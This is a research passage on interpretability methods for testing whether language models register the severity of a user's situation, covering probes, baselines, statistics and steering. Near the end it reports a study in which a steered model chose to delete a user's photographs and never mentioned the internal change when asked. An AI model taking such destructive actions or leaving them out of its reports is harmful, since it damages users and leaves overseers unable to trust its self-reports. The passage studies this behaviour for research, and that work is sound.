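The information an activation R carries about a property T is H(T) − H(T | R), where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(T | R) is what remains once the activation is known. A weak probe underestimates this information, so researchers should use the best probe they can find, however complex. A model's activations provably contain no more information about a property than the sentence itself does, since the model computes them from the sentence.

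That proof creates a difficulty for severity. An overdose message already contains the drug and the dose, so a sufficiently powerful probe could work out the danger from the input embeddings alone. Information in this sense can't separate a model that has registered the danger from one that has merely passed the text along. What matters is how easily a simple readout can extract the danger, and Pimentel and colleagues agree that the field needs a formal definition of ease. Their own comparison is the gain, which subtracts the information in a simplified version of the activation, such as the word without its context:

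gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

For parts of speech, BERT had a higher estimate than the context-free control in only five of eleven languages. The lexical baseline built from input embeddings allows the same kind of comparison for severity.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a way to measure ease. Suppose one person has the activations and the labels, and another has only the activations. The description length is the number of bits the first person must send so that the second can recover every label. In the online version, the labels go out in blocks, and both people retrain the same probe after each block on everything sent so far:

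L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1 | activations)

Here K is the number of classes, t₁ is the size of the first block and p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A label adds 0.15 bits to the total if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 1 bit if the probe gives it 0.5. If the activations encode the property in a simple way, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the total stays small.

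Voita and Titov's large probe on ELMo's first layer predicted 97.5% of the real tags and 91.9% of the random ones correctly. The accuracies were close, but encoding the real tags took 96 kilobits, compared with 515 for the random ones. A severity study can get much of the benefit of measuring code length by plotting AUROC against the number of training messages.

These measures are unnecessary for an emotion vector because nobody fitted it to severity labels. Researchers still need to check whether a meaningless direction would have scored as well, and whether the test messages differ in something besides danger. Noël similarly points out that when researchers compute a direction on one set of prompts and score it on another, the free choice is how they construct it.

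### Baselines to run

| Baseline | What the researcher does | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Retrains the probe, or recomputes the direction, with the labels in random order | The procedure produces high scores without the property |
| Random directions | Scores the test messages on many directions that carry no meaning | Almost any direction separates these messages |
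| Untrained model | Repeats everything on a copy of the model with random weights | The text separates the messages without any learned processing |
| Length alone | Gives a classifier only the number of tokens | Dangerous messages are systematically longer or shorter |
| Source alone | Gives a classifier only the origin of each message | The probe could be detecting where messages come from |

Noël shows that a meaningless direction can score high. He took published directions for detecting that a prompt announces an evaluation, each an average of differences between paired activations, and randomly flipped the sign of each difference before averaging. The resulting directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. They scored this high because the published score is the AUROC's distance from 0.5, above or below, at whichever layer makes that distance largest. The right baseline for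 such a score is what a meaningless direction gets under the same rules, not 0.5.

The researcher would make a baseline for an emotion vector by assigning the 205,200 stories to the 171 emotions at random, then averaging, subtracting and cleaning as before. A few hundred such vectors would show how large a rise across the dose series can occur by chance. This takes little compute because it reuses stored activations.

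However, a shuffle test can't show that a probe has picked up the intended property, because shuffling breaks every link between the labels and the text, including links unrelated to that property. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish three kinds of reasoning. The probes were 100% accurate at layer 32 of 40, and none of 5,000 shuffles came close. But because each kind of reasoning came from its own dataset, a probe that recognised only the datasets would have achieved the same result.

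Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove the dataset's identity, the number of answer options and the length of the reply from the activations. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance. They conclude that format explained the whole separation, but the experiment can't establish this. Each kind of reasoning had its own dataset, so removing the dataset's identity also removed the kind of reasoning, whatever the probe had learned. Their layer curve is more useful because it shows accuracy rising with depth from near chance, even though the probe could have inferred the labels from format alone. A severity score that improves with depth could therefore also depend on format.

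When each source contains both classes, the researcher can shuffle the labels within each source instead. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still use differences between sources, so the real probe can outperform it only by using something else. This is impossible with Sahoo and colleagues' data, because every item in a dataset has the same label.

Random directions need the same pattern of variance as the activations at the chosen token. Their length matters for steering, where a longer vector changes the activations more, but it doesn't affect scores, because the projection and the cosine both divide by it. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, a study of how models assign blame, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) therefore use the same steering strength when they compare a learned direction with a random one and with one from a shuffled-label probe.

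An untrained model is a stricter baseline than guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports results for probes that predict the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT. All of them beat guessing by a wide margin. None was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, although the later layers showed a trend in favor of the trained model. A network with random weights still preserves information about which words a text contains, which is often enough to predict a review's sentiment.

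A randomised baseline can also keep the trained embeddings and randomise only the layers above them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this baseline on a small model, Pythia-160m, to test how well probes can locate places on a map from their names. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Adding random layers lowered that to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, leaving it well above the result for random layers. Outside researchers can run this baseline only on open models.

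Prompt length is an easy baseline to forget. In Noël's data, it separated harmful from harmless instructions with an AUROC of 0.799, but evaluation prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of only 0.595. Length could also correlate with seriousness, since people in trouble may write more because they explain what happened, or less because they are in a hurry.

### Holding out templates, topics and sources

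Testing on unseen messages guards against memorising only if those messages differ from the training messages in the relevant way. Suppose a researcher writes each template at five doses and puts a random 80% of the prompts in the training set. A test prompt then has about a 99.8% chance of sharing its template with at least one training prompt. If some templates are more dangerous than others on average, the probe can predict danger from the template without using the dose.

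*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how differences in task difficulty can inflate a predictor's overall AUROC. An AI agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, failing one task once and the other nine times. A predictor that uses only the task's identity scores each attempt with that task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. Its AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 attempts but 0.50 within each task, because all ten attempts at a task get the same score. On a full benchmark, such a predictor reached an overall AUROC of 0.945 but stayed at 0.50 within tasks.

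The gap arises because most pairs in a pooled AUROC compare examples from different tasks. In the agent data, more than 99.93% of pairs did. In a severity test with ten templates of equal size, each balanced between dangerous and safe cases, 90% of pairs would compare examples from different templates. The researcher should therefore compute the AUROC within each template, average the results, and report the pooled AUROC beside that average.

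All examples from the same group should also stay on one side of the split. Yu and colleagues wrote stories from 11 templates covering eight types of scenario. They trained each probe on seven types and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for every type. They also kept Chinese and English apart, since a story could otherwise be in the training set and its translation in the test set. A severity study could train on falls, fires and poisonings and test on chest pain. It could also split by source, training on messages written by a language model or a doctor and testing on messages from real users.

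### A worked example from the triage data

The AUROC of 0.83 mentioned earlier, for a score that knows only the source of each case in the data of Basu and colleagues, comes from a short calculation. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards and 68 of the 256 benign cases, and the rest were real messages from patients or notes about them. The score is 1 for anything the physician wrote and 0 for anything else. Comparing every hazard with every benign case gives 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs:

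| Hazard from | Benign case from | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Patient records | 132 × 188 = 24,816 | Correct |
| Physician | Physician | 132 × 68 = 8,976 | Tied |
| Patient records | Patient records | 12 × 188 = 2,256 | Tied |
| Patient records | Physician | 12 × 68 = 816 | Wrong |

Ties count half, so

AUROC = (24,816 + 11,232 / 2) / 36,864 = 0.83

The best probe, at layer 23, scored 0.982. Guessing scores 0.5, so the source alone could account for about two-thirds of the probe's improvement over guessing. Even the lowest-scoring of the 28 layers, layer 3, reached 0.954. Layer 0 scored 0.964, so the next 23 layers added less than 0.02.

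The same arithmetic shows that the probe must have used something besides the source to separate hazards from benign cases. An AUROC of 0.982 means that it ranked about 680 pairs wrongly. Even if all of these were same-source pairs, it would have ranked 94% of the same-source pairs correctly. If they were all among the physician's own cases, it would still have ranked 92% of those pairs correctly. These percentages treat the AUROC as a single count over all pairs, and would change a little if it were averaged over the five cross-validation folds instead.

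Layer 0 ranked at least 85% of the physician's own pairs correctly, although little of the model's processing has happened by then. It may have done so by vocabulary, since the physician chose the words for both classes and may have described hazards in a recognisable way.

The limit is much weaker for the real messages. If every error were among the real-message pairs, the probe would have been right on only 70% of them. At the lower end of the reported confidence interval, 0.968, that minimum drops to 48%, no better than guessing. The pooled result is therefore almost no evidence of how well the probe works on the messages a monitor would receive.

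Basu and colleagues don't report the probe's results separately for each source, and their cross-validation mixed both sources in every fold. They separate the sources only for the model's replies, which flagged 62 of the physician's 132 hazards (47%) and 3 of the 12 real ones (25%). An AUROC within the physician's cases would show how much the source inflated the probe's result, and 200 cases are enough to estimate a value near 0.95 to within about 0.03. An AUROC within the real messages would show whether the probe works on them, but with 12 hazards a value of 0.90 has a margin of about ±0.12. Reducing that to ±0.05 would take about 70 real hazards. Ruling out word matching within a source would also require a lexical baseline trained and tested on the same split.

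### When held-out data are too similar

Sofroniew and colleagues' classifier for lasting emotion, described earlier, shows that even a proper held-out set can mislead. They tested it on the 10% of dialogues they had kept out of training. Guessing among the 15 emotions would be right 6.7% of the time.

| What the character does | Accuracy on held-out dialogues |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 0.713 |
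| Hides it | 0.760 |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 0.386 |
| Writes a story | 0.760 |
| Talks about other people | 0.826 |

Even the lowest figure is almost six times chance. But the classifier's scores on ordinary documents were very low overall, and the passages it scored highest had little emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to quirks of the training dialogues.

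The classifier was more accurate when characters hid their emotion or talked about somebody else than when they expressed their emotion openly. It may therefore have relied on other traces that the instruction to write, say, a guilty character left in the text, rather than mainly on the character's emotion.

The held-out dialogues came from the same prompts and the same writer as the training dialogues, so they shared those traces. Such a test can show that a probe hasn't memorised individual texts, but not that it learned the intended property, because every regularity in the training data is also in the test data. The high-stakes probes described earlier had a milder form of this weakness, with much higher AUROCs on held-out synthetic messages than on real conversations.

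Researchers should test a severity probe on ordinary conversations, from a different source than its training data, and read the messages that score highest. They should worry if the top hundred are mostly long messages or legal notices. The emotion vectors derived from stories in Anthropic's study passed this kind of check, since the top passages for each vector generally illustrated its emotion.

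### Choosing in advance and counting comparisons

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found apparent brain activity that predicted the people's emotions. They had tested many small brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, and some regions passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this experiment.

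A severity study can easily run thousands of tests. With 171 emotion vectors, 28 layers and three tokens, there are 14,364 possible scores. If none were related to danger, about 718 would still be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A researcher who chooses one vector, one layer and one token before looking at any scores runs a single test. The "afraid" vector, a layer two-thirds of the way through the model and the last token of the user's message would be a natural choice, since Anthropic's study already suggests the first two. Noël wrote down two predictions before examining additional models, and one of them failed. Readers would probably never have learned of that failure if Noël had made the predictions afterwards.

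Choosing the best layer from the data is particularly unreliable. Noël resampled the items in one published study and found that the best layer moved across 26% of the model's depth in the typical case and 83% in the worst. The top layers performed almost equally well, so small changes in the data changed which one scored best. Basu and colleagues chose among 112 combinations of 28 layers and four regularisation strengths, and reported the best combination's AUROC from the same cross-validation they used to select it. The resulting bias can't be large in their study because all 28 layers scored so similarly, but it could be with a weaker signal or fewer cases.

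If no layer is obvious in advance, the researcher can choose it on one set of templates and report the result on another. The alternative is to include the choice in the baseline. For each of B shuffles, the researcher repeats the entire search and keeps the highest score, then computes

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data) / (B + 1)

This p-value is valid for any number of shuffles, B, but it can't go below 1 / (B + 1). The minimum is 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.0099 with 100. Sahoo and colleagues compared a steering direction with 20 random ones and reported p = 0.286, which is 6/21, so five of the random directions must have done at least as well.

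The Bonferroni correction, the simplest for many tests, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For 171 vectors, each p-value would have to be below 0.0003, which takes at least 3,419 shuffles. This is stricter than necessary because many emotion vectors are near-duplicates. Repeating the whole search in each shuffle accounts for their overlap, and a hundred shuffles are then enough.

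Another correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false findings among those that pass. Basu and colleagues used it to identify 3,695 of 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features as associated with hazards. At their threshold of 5%, no more than about 185 of these should be due to chance. However, corrections for multiple tests don't address confounds. A feature that responds only to the physician's style would also pass, because style is associated with hazards in these data.

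### Templates as the unit, and intervals for small samples

Fifty prompts from five templates aren't fifty independent pieces of evidence. If one template happens to suit the "afraid" vector, all ten of its prompts will score well. Noël traces the mistake of treating such prompts as independent to a problem Herbert Clark described in 1973, in which psychology researchers tested a handful of words and generalised to the whole language.

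Let the effect of danger vary between templates with a standard deviation of σ_t, and between prompts of the same template with σ_p. With k templates and n measurements of the effect in each, the standard error of the average effect is

SE = √(σ_t² / k + σ_p² / (k n))

Suppose both standard deviations are 0.10. These are the results for three designs:

| Templates | Measurements per template | Standard error |
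|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.032 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.024 |

Doubling the number of templates reduces the error by almost a third, but using ten times as many prompts barely reduces it. A researcher who treated the 50 measurements in the first design as independent would report an error of 0.020 instead of 0.035.

Noël's comparison of four models suggests that real data can be more lopsided than this. Only 0.8% of the variance in scores came from the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.80 is the conventional target, the comparison's reliability would have risen to just 0.021 with unlimited test items, but to 0.541 with unlimited wordings. Assuming larger differences between the models, he estimates that about nine wordings would reach the target. A claim that one model registers danger better than another therefore needs many wordings, even if each model's own result looks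 clear.

The simplest analysis reduces each template to one score, such as the interaction between the size of a number and what it refers to. Suppose six templates give scores of 0.22, 0.31, 0.05, 0.18, −0.04 and 0.24 (invented numbers). Their mean is 0.16 and their standard deviation is 0.13. With six values, the 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 2.57 standard errors, which runs from 0.02 to 0.30. The effect is probably real, but it could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate.

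A sign-flip test, unlike that interval, doesn't assume a normal distribution. If danger had no effect, each template's value would be as likely to be negative as positive. There are 64 ways to assign signs to six values, and only two give a mean of at least 0.16, so p = 2/64, or 0.03. With four templates there are 16 ways, so p can't be lower than 1/16, or 0.06, even if all four values are large and positive. This one-sided test therefore needs at least five templates to reach the 5% level.

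AUROCs from small samples are imprecise. For a true AUROC of 0.80 and equal numbers of dangerous and safe messages, the standard formula gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.20 with 10 messages in each group, ±0.11 with 30 and ±0.06 with 100. These margins assume the messages are independent, so they are too narrow when several messages come from one template.

A perfect result on a small control set also needs a confidence interval. Keeman's probe flagged none of 24 vivid but unemotional texts, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 14%. Anthropic's hand-written sets of twelve and eight messages are even smaller, and its single pair of Tylenol messages is too little data to calculate an interval.

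## Whether the model uses the signal, and what may then be claimed

The controls described so far show that the activations carry information about the danger, but not that the model uses it when it replies. To test whether it does, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the reply changes too.

### Why a readable signal may do nothing

Each layer responds only to some directions in the activations it receives. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (1, 1) after a message about a safe dose and (3, 3) after one about a dangerous dose. A probe uses only the first number, while the layers that determine whether the reply includes a warning use only the second. The probe separates the two messages. But if a researcher raises the first number from 1 to 3 after the safe message, the probe's score rises and the reply stays the same.

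A model could easily contain a signal of how serious a user's situation is without using it in the reply. It is trained to predict all kinds of text, including what a person is likely to write next. Someone who reports an overdose may go on to mention a hospital, so information about the danger would help predict the rest of the user's message.

### Changing the activations while the text stays the same

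There are three main ways to intervene. In the formulas below, d is a severity direction of length 1, h is an activation, and h_mild and h_severe are the activations at the same token in the mild and severe versions of a prompt.

| Intervention | New activation | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | h + α d | Whether a higher score makes the reply more urgent |
| Removal | h − (h · d) d | Whether the reply becomes less urgent without the signal |
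| Swapping one component | h_mild + ((h_severe − h_mild) · d) d | Whether the natural difference along d affects the reply |

Researchers more often swap the whole activation, a method called activation patching. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes running the model on one input, replacing its activations at some layer with those from a contrasting input, and checking whether the behaviour changes to match. This works badly at the changed digit of a dose prompt because the whole activation there includes the digit itself, so swapping it in an early layer is almost the same as editing the text. Swapping only the component along d avoids this problem.

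Any large disturbance can change a reply, so each intervention needs a control that uses random directions of the same length. We can measure the effect with a margin m, the log-probability of an urgent reply minus that of a reassuring one. As an invented example, suppose m is −2.0 for the mild prompt and 3.0 for the severe one. The swap raises m for the mild prompt to −0.5, while a random change of the same length raises it to −1.9. The swap's effect beyond the random change is −0.5 − (−1.9) = 1.4. The two prompts differ by 5.0, so the direction accounts for about 28% of the difference.

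*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) is a good template for a dose test because its prompts also contain a number that matters, the score lost by getting help. The researchers swapped activations at that number and at the last token of the prompt, in both directions, using 512 questions and three small models. They used 128 other questions to choose the layer for each position. As controls, they made random changes of equal length and also replaced activations with themselves, which should change nothing.

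### A changed reply is not yet a changed judgement

Steering can produce the right reply through a process the model would not normally use. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, show how this differs from the model's normal process, using a task in which the correct next step is always known. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to apply a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then edited the activation at one written state so that it represented a different state, without changing the text.

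In the two versions of the task, the next state matched the edited value in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits. When the researchers changed the upcoming move, the next state changed to match. The model was therefore using the edited value to compute the next state, not just shifting towards a particular answer.

Ordinary steering vectors, by contrast, did very little at a natural length. Shih and colleagues built one to put verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model and one to translate English into Spanish in a Llama model. At full length both vectors changed the answers, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the median change that the task itself produced in the activations.

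When they replaced the activation at one layer with the one the model naturally has when it performs the task, they got less than 2% of the gain from replacing it at every remaining layer. Later layers can probably retrieve the original information from earlier tokens. Replacing the activation at one layer and one token may therefore have little effect even when the model uses the information.

For severity, the equivalent of changing the upcoming move is changing the question. If steering a safe-dose message along d makes the model treat the dose as dangerous, the model should become more likely to answer "yes" to "Is this dose dangerous?" and "no" to "Is this dose safe?" A vector that makes "yes" more likely under both questions is promoting the word rather than changing how the model judges the dose. The steering strength should start at the average gap in scores between safe and dangerous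 messages, so that the test covers changes of a size that occurs naturally.

### Emotion vectors and preferences in two models

The best-known steering result with emotion vectors concerns preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of activities and turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Some emotion scores, measured on the words that describe an activity, correlated closely with these ratings, including "blissful" at 0.71 and "hostile" at −0.74.

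The team then steered the model on the descriptions of half the activities and left the other half unsteered. They tried 35 emotion vectors, each scaled to half the average length of the activations. "Blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity rated 212 points above another wins about 77% of their comparisons. Across the 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the emotion's score had predicted preferences.

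All 35 vectors had the same strength, so the size of the disturbance can't explain why some raised the ratings and others lowered them. This is good evidence that these directions affect the model's choices. But the vectors overlap along the pleasantness axis, so they provide far fewer than 35 independent confirmations.

Hong repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and got a correlation of −0.962. The vectors for emotions that were associated with preferred activities now made the steered activities slightly less preferred. Only 3 of the 35 vectors moved the ratings in the expected direction.

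Hong attributes the reversal to the 12 of the 32 steered activities that were unpleasant, misaligned or unsafe. According to Hong, positive emotions raised the scores of helpful and engaging activities, as expected, but lowered the scores of these twelve so much that the average fell. An earlier run with fewer kinds of activity supports this, because steering with "grateful" raised the average. However, Anthropic's activities fell into the same eight categories and the average didn't reverse, so Hong's explanation holds only if Llama also reacts differently from Claude. Averages for each category would show whether Llama does.

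The effects were also tiny. Steering with "content" lowered the ratings by 4.6 points, a gap at which the higher-rated activity wins 50.7% of comparisons. Hong attributes the small effect to Llama's weaker preferences, since its ratings spanned about 690 points and Claude's spanned roughly 2,500. But that difference in span accounts for only a factor of 3.6, and the effect of "blissful" on Claude was 46 times as large as the effect of "content" on Llama. Hong steered at a single layer and Anthropic at several, which may explain part of the rest. Hong reports no results for random directions, so it is hard to say how much of the 4.6-point change is specific to emotion.

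Hong steered with the 35 vectors whose scores correlated most strongly with preference, whereas Anthropic chose vectors that covered the range. Leaving out the middle of the range tends to inflate a correlation, so −0.962 does not establish Hong's suggestion that the relationship was tighter than in Claude. A correlation also ignores the size of the effect, so a consistent but negligible effect can give a correlation close to 1 or −1. A steering test on severity should therefore specify the expected sign in advance and report how much the replies change.

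### Fear steering and damaged buildings

*FearCaut-Qwen* comes closer to severity because its model judges danger. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes images as well as text, labelled 65 buildings green, yellow or red from photographs taken after earthquakes, where red means unsafe to enter. The fear direction came from photographs of frightening scenes, minus the average for neutral ones. Filters had removed pictures of rubble, disasters and damaged buildings, so the direction couldn't simply be a detector of collapsed walls.

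Adding the direction raised the share of red buildings that the model labelled red (its recall) by 0.486. A happiness direction of the same relative strength raised it by 0.027, or one building out of 37. The intervention was fairly small, changing the activations by about 7% of their length, compared with 50% in Anthropic's preference experiment.

| Condition | Unsafe buildings labelled red (of 37) | Other buildings labelled red (of 28) | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
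|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 2.17 |
| Random direction added | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells danger from safety from how readily they report danger. Let H be the share of unsafe buildings labelled red, F the share of other buildings labelled red, and z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Then

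d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means the model answers "red" on less evidence. Fear changed c a lot but didn't improve discrimination. The fall in d′ is less certain, because a random direction lowered d′ slightly more than fear did and because the baseline, which had no false alarms, depends on a correction that adds half a case to each count.

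If the fear score feeds into the decision, steering should shift the criterion, because it adds the same vector to every case. This raises the scores of safe and unsafe buildings alike and leaves the gap between them roughly unchanged. Such a shift therefore doesn't count against the idea that a model uses a signal. But a severity test must include safe messages, because steering that produced emergency advice for everyone would look like a success if only dangerous messages were tested.

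It is less clear how the model reached the label "red". The model first described the damage and then chose a label, and steering only during the description produced 94% of the effect. But adding fear and subtracting it both made the descriptions more severe on average, even though the labels moved in opposite directions. The study also found no usable steering strength for a sadness direction, so it can't separate the effect of fear from that of negative feeling in general.

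### The missing test on a user's danger

None of these experiments changes a severity signal in a model that is answering a person in trouble, and no published experiment appears to. Two studies come close. In one, Goel and colleagues removed the refusal direction from two models, at every layer and token, as the models replied to real posts about suicide. They used random directions of matched length as controls. With the refusal direction removed, the models engaged with more of the posts, but their replies didn't reliably become safer and in several cases became riskier. This shows that a direction can control whether a model engages with someone at risk, but it doesn't show whether the model takes the degree of risk into account.

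*Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) steered models in mental health conversations by subtracting directions linked to how a message is framed. Moderate steering changed how several models responded, and stronger steering partly undid the change. A severity test should therefore try several steering strengths, since testing only one could miss an effect or get its sign wrong.

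### Four attempts to correct missed hazards

Basu and colleagues tried to make models act on hazards they had missed in messages about patients. Qwen 2.5 7B's activations had separated hazards from harmless cases almost perfectly, but its replies flagged 65 of 144 hazards, or 45%. A second model, Steerling-8B, flagged 51. Its computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts that a researcher can turn up or down.

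| Intervention | Misses corrected | Correct detections lost | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning off 20 hazard concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrected, 29 lost |
| Fixing 20 sparse-autoencoder features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 lost |
| Adding a direction at layer 22 of Qwen, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | None reported |
| Adding a direction at layer 23 of Qwen, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | None at this strength |

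The last intervention was the best on Qwen and corrected 24% of the misses. At half that strength, the same direction gave a net gain of 10 cases while a random direction gave a net loss of 6, so the choice of direction probably mattered. In Steerling-8B, random concepts corrected more misses than hazard concepts did.

Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge of the hazards and fails to act on it. That is one explanation, but their interventions don't test it directly. They computed the direction for these interventions by subtracting the average activation for hazards the model missed from the average for hazards it caught. Both groups are hazards, so this direction doesn't run from safe to dangerous. Its cosine with the safe-to-dangerous direction was 0.50.

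The way they counted misses makes the direction harder still to interpret. A reply counted as flagging a hazard only if it contained a listed phrase, such as "call your doctor". Many replies used unlisted wording, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better list raised the detection rate to 73%, or 105 hazards. If those include the original 65, about half of the 79 supposed misses had flagged the hazard. Basu and colleagues say this doesn't bias their estimates because they applied the same list before and after steering. But they also used the list to sort cases into caught and missed, so the direction may partly separate two ways of phrasing advice, and some corrections may only be changes of wording.

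The steering may also have been too weak. Basu and colleagues scaled their direction to a length of 1 and added up to 10 times that. The image-reading Qwen model in the earthquake study has the same number of layers and the same width as their text-only model, and its activations around layer 23 are about 244 to 391 long. If the text-only model's activations are similar in length, the strongest steering changed them by 3% to 4% and the standard strength by less than half a percent. The benefit was still growing at the highest strength they tried. They also added the direction only at the last token, although their probe had averaged over the whole message.

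The sparse autoencoder result is also suspicious because no replies changed, even though rebuilding an activation from such features normally introduces errors that should change at least a few. Basu and colleagues take this to mean that later layers compensated, but they would have seen the same result if the intervention had never reached the model. Steering on a property already known to respond, such as refusal, would have settled which explanation was right.

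In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe identified these failures with 71.6% accuracy, only 4.9 points better than always guessing the more common class. Liu tried 29 steering set-ups on 1,273 questions, and none improved the answers, although the same code did steer refusals.

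Removing the signal, however, lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while ten random removals raised it by 0.3 points on average. Liu concludes that the direction overlaps with what the model needs to answer the question. A model can therefore depend on a direction even if adding to it doesn't improve the answers, so a failure to correct mistakes is poor evidence that a signal goes unused.

A poor direction and a weak method together seem enough to explain the hazard results, which leave open whether the model uses what the probe detects. A fairer test would add the direction that points from harmless cases to hazards, fitted on cases kept out of the test and applied across the message at several strengths. It would also count false alarms among the 256 harmless cases, for which the published steering results include no figures. Even a positive result would need careful interpretation, since much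 of what that probe detects may be wording and source.

### What it takes to represent a danger

Philosophers have asked when part of a system represents something rather than merely correlating with it. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Jacqueline Harding proposes three conditions for language models: the activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

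Tree rings show why the first condition isn't enough. They carry information about a tree's age, but they don't guide what the tree does, and an odd ring isn't a mistake on the tree's part. A severity score could likewise carry information about the user's situation that the model doesn't use. Steering, removal and swapping test the second condition.

To test the third, a researcher needs doses that the model misclassifies when asked about them in a separate conversation. If the score reflects the model's own assessment, it should be low for a message that reports a dangerous dose the model classified as safe, and high for one that reports a safe dose it classified as dangerous. The benchmark of painkiller questions mentioned earlier could supply such errors, and smaller models probably make more of them.

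In these cases the facts and the model's verdict always disagree, so an AUROC of 0.80 against the verdict is 0.20 against the facts. An AUROC well above 0.5 against the verdict means that the score follows the model's mistakes. The score should come from the user's tokens, because at the pre-response token it could reflect the planned reply.

A score that follows the facts instead would be harder to interpret. The model may have the right information and fail to use it when asked, or the probe may be detecting cues in the text that the model does not use. The second explanation is especially likely for a probe trained on doctors' labels, because its training rewards it for being right even where the model is wrong. An emotion vector is not trained this way, so it is better suited to this test.

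Steering can also create the mistake. If a researcher changes the score of a safe-dose message to that of a dangerous one and the model then advises the user as if the dose were dangerous, the model is acting on a false value. The edited states in Shih and colleagues' experiment worked this way, so they are an unusually clear case of all three conditions.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, proposes four criteria for counting a model's internal representation as a belief, which are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. For a severity score, coherence would require the same value for 8 g and 8000 mg of a drug, and uniformity would require one direction to work for overdoses, house fires and chest pain. Both are matters of degree, and a model might track danger well in medicine and badly elsewhere.

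### Why asking the model is no substitute

The test concerns what the model registers before it replies to an ordinary message. Asking the model how serious the user's situation is would be much simpler, and the answer can be useful to a monitor. But the question changes the activations, and the answer shows what the model concludes when asked.

*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) measured how much asking a model about its state changes a probe's score for that state. The researchers trained probes for four states, such as wellbeing and interest, in eight models and tracked the scores through 100 conversations per model. After each of the model's responses, they asked it in a separate branch of the conversation to rate its state from 0 to 9. The question moved the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the score at the same position after the user's real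 next message. A question about the length of the last response moved the score just as far.

Where ratings and the score had a significant positive link, the score explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings when it was read after the question, but only 2.0% when it was read before. The later reading comes from the token that produces the rating, so it may partly reflect the number the model is about to give. A rating was more closely linked to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, and the links were no more specific in larger models.

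The ratings reflected the model's internal states to some extent, since steering along a probe changed them in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations. But each rating reflects several states, mainly after the question has altered them, so it can't replace a reading taken before the question. A rating of the user's danger could have the same problem, though the study didn't test one.

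A model may also fail to report something that clearly affects it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added the pain direction of Tagliabue and colleagues to three open models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them what had changed. The largest, Qwen2.5-32B, never named pain in 2,880 steered trials. Even when the direction stayed active during the question, pain was named in at most 1.9% of trials at the strength used in the original work.

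The information was still present at the point where the report begins, where probes distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. It also affected the model's behavior. Given a choice between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B chose to delete the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain direction, compared with 16% to 29% under sadness. Anyone relying on the model's own account would have missed this change, despite its serious consequences.

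Ferrara could train the models to report the added state correctly on every held-out task, so they were able to use the information in their answers. However, when two of the models were trained on some states and tested on others, they named the new states in at most 6% of cases. Training a model to report severity would be much like training a probe and would need the same controls for wording, tone and source. An artificial push along one direction may also be harder to report than a state that arises from reading a message.

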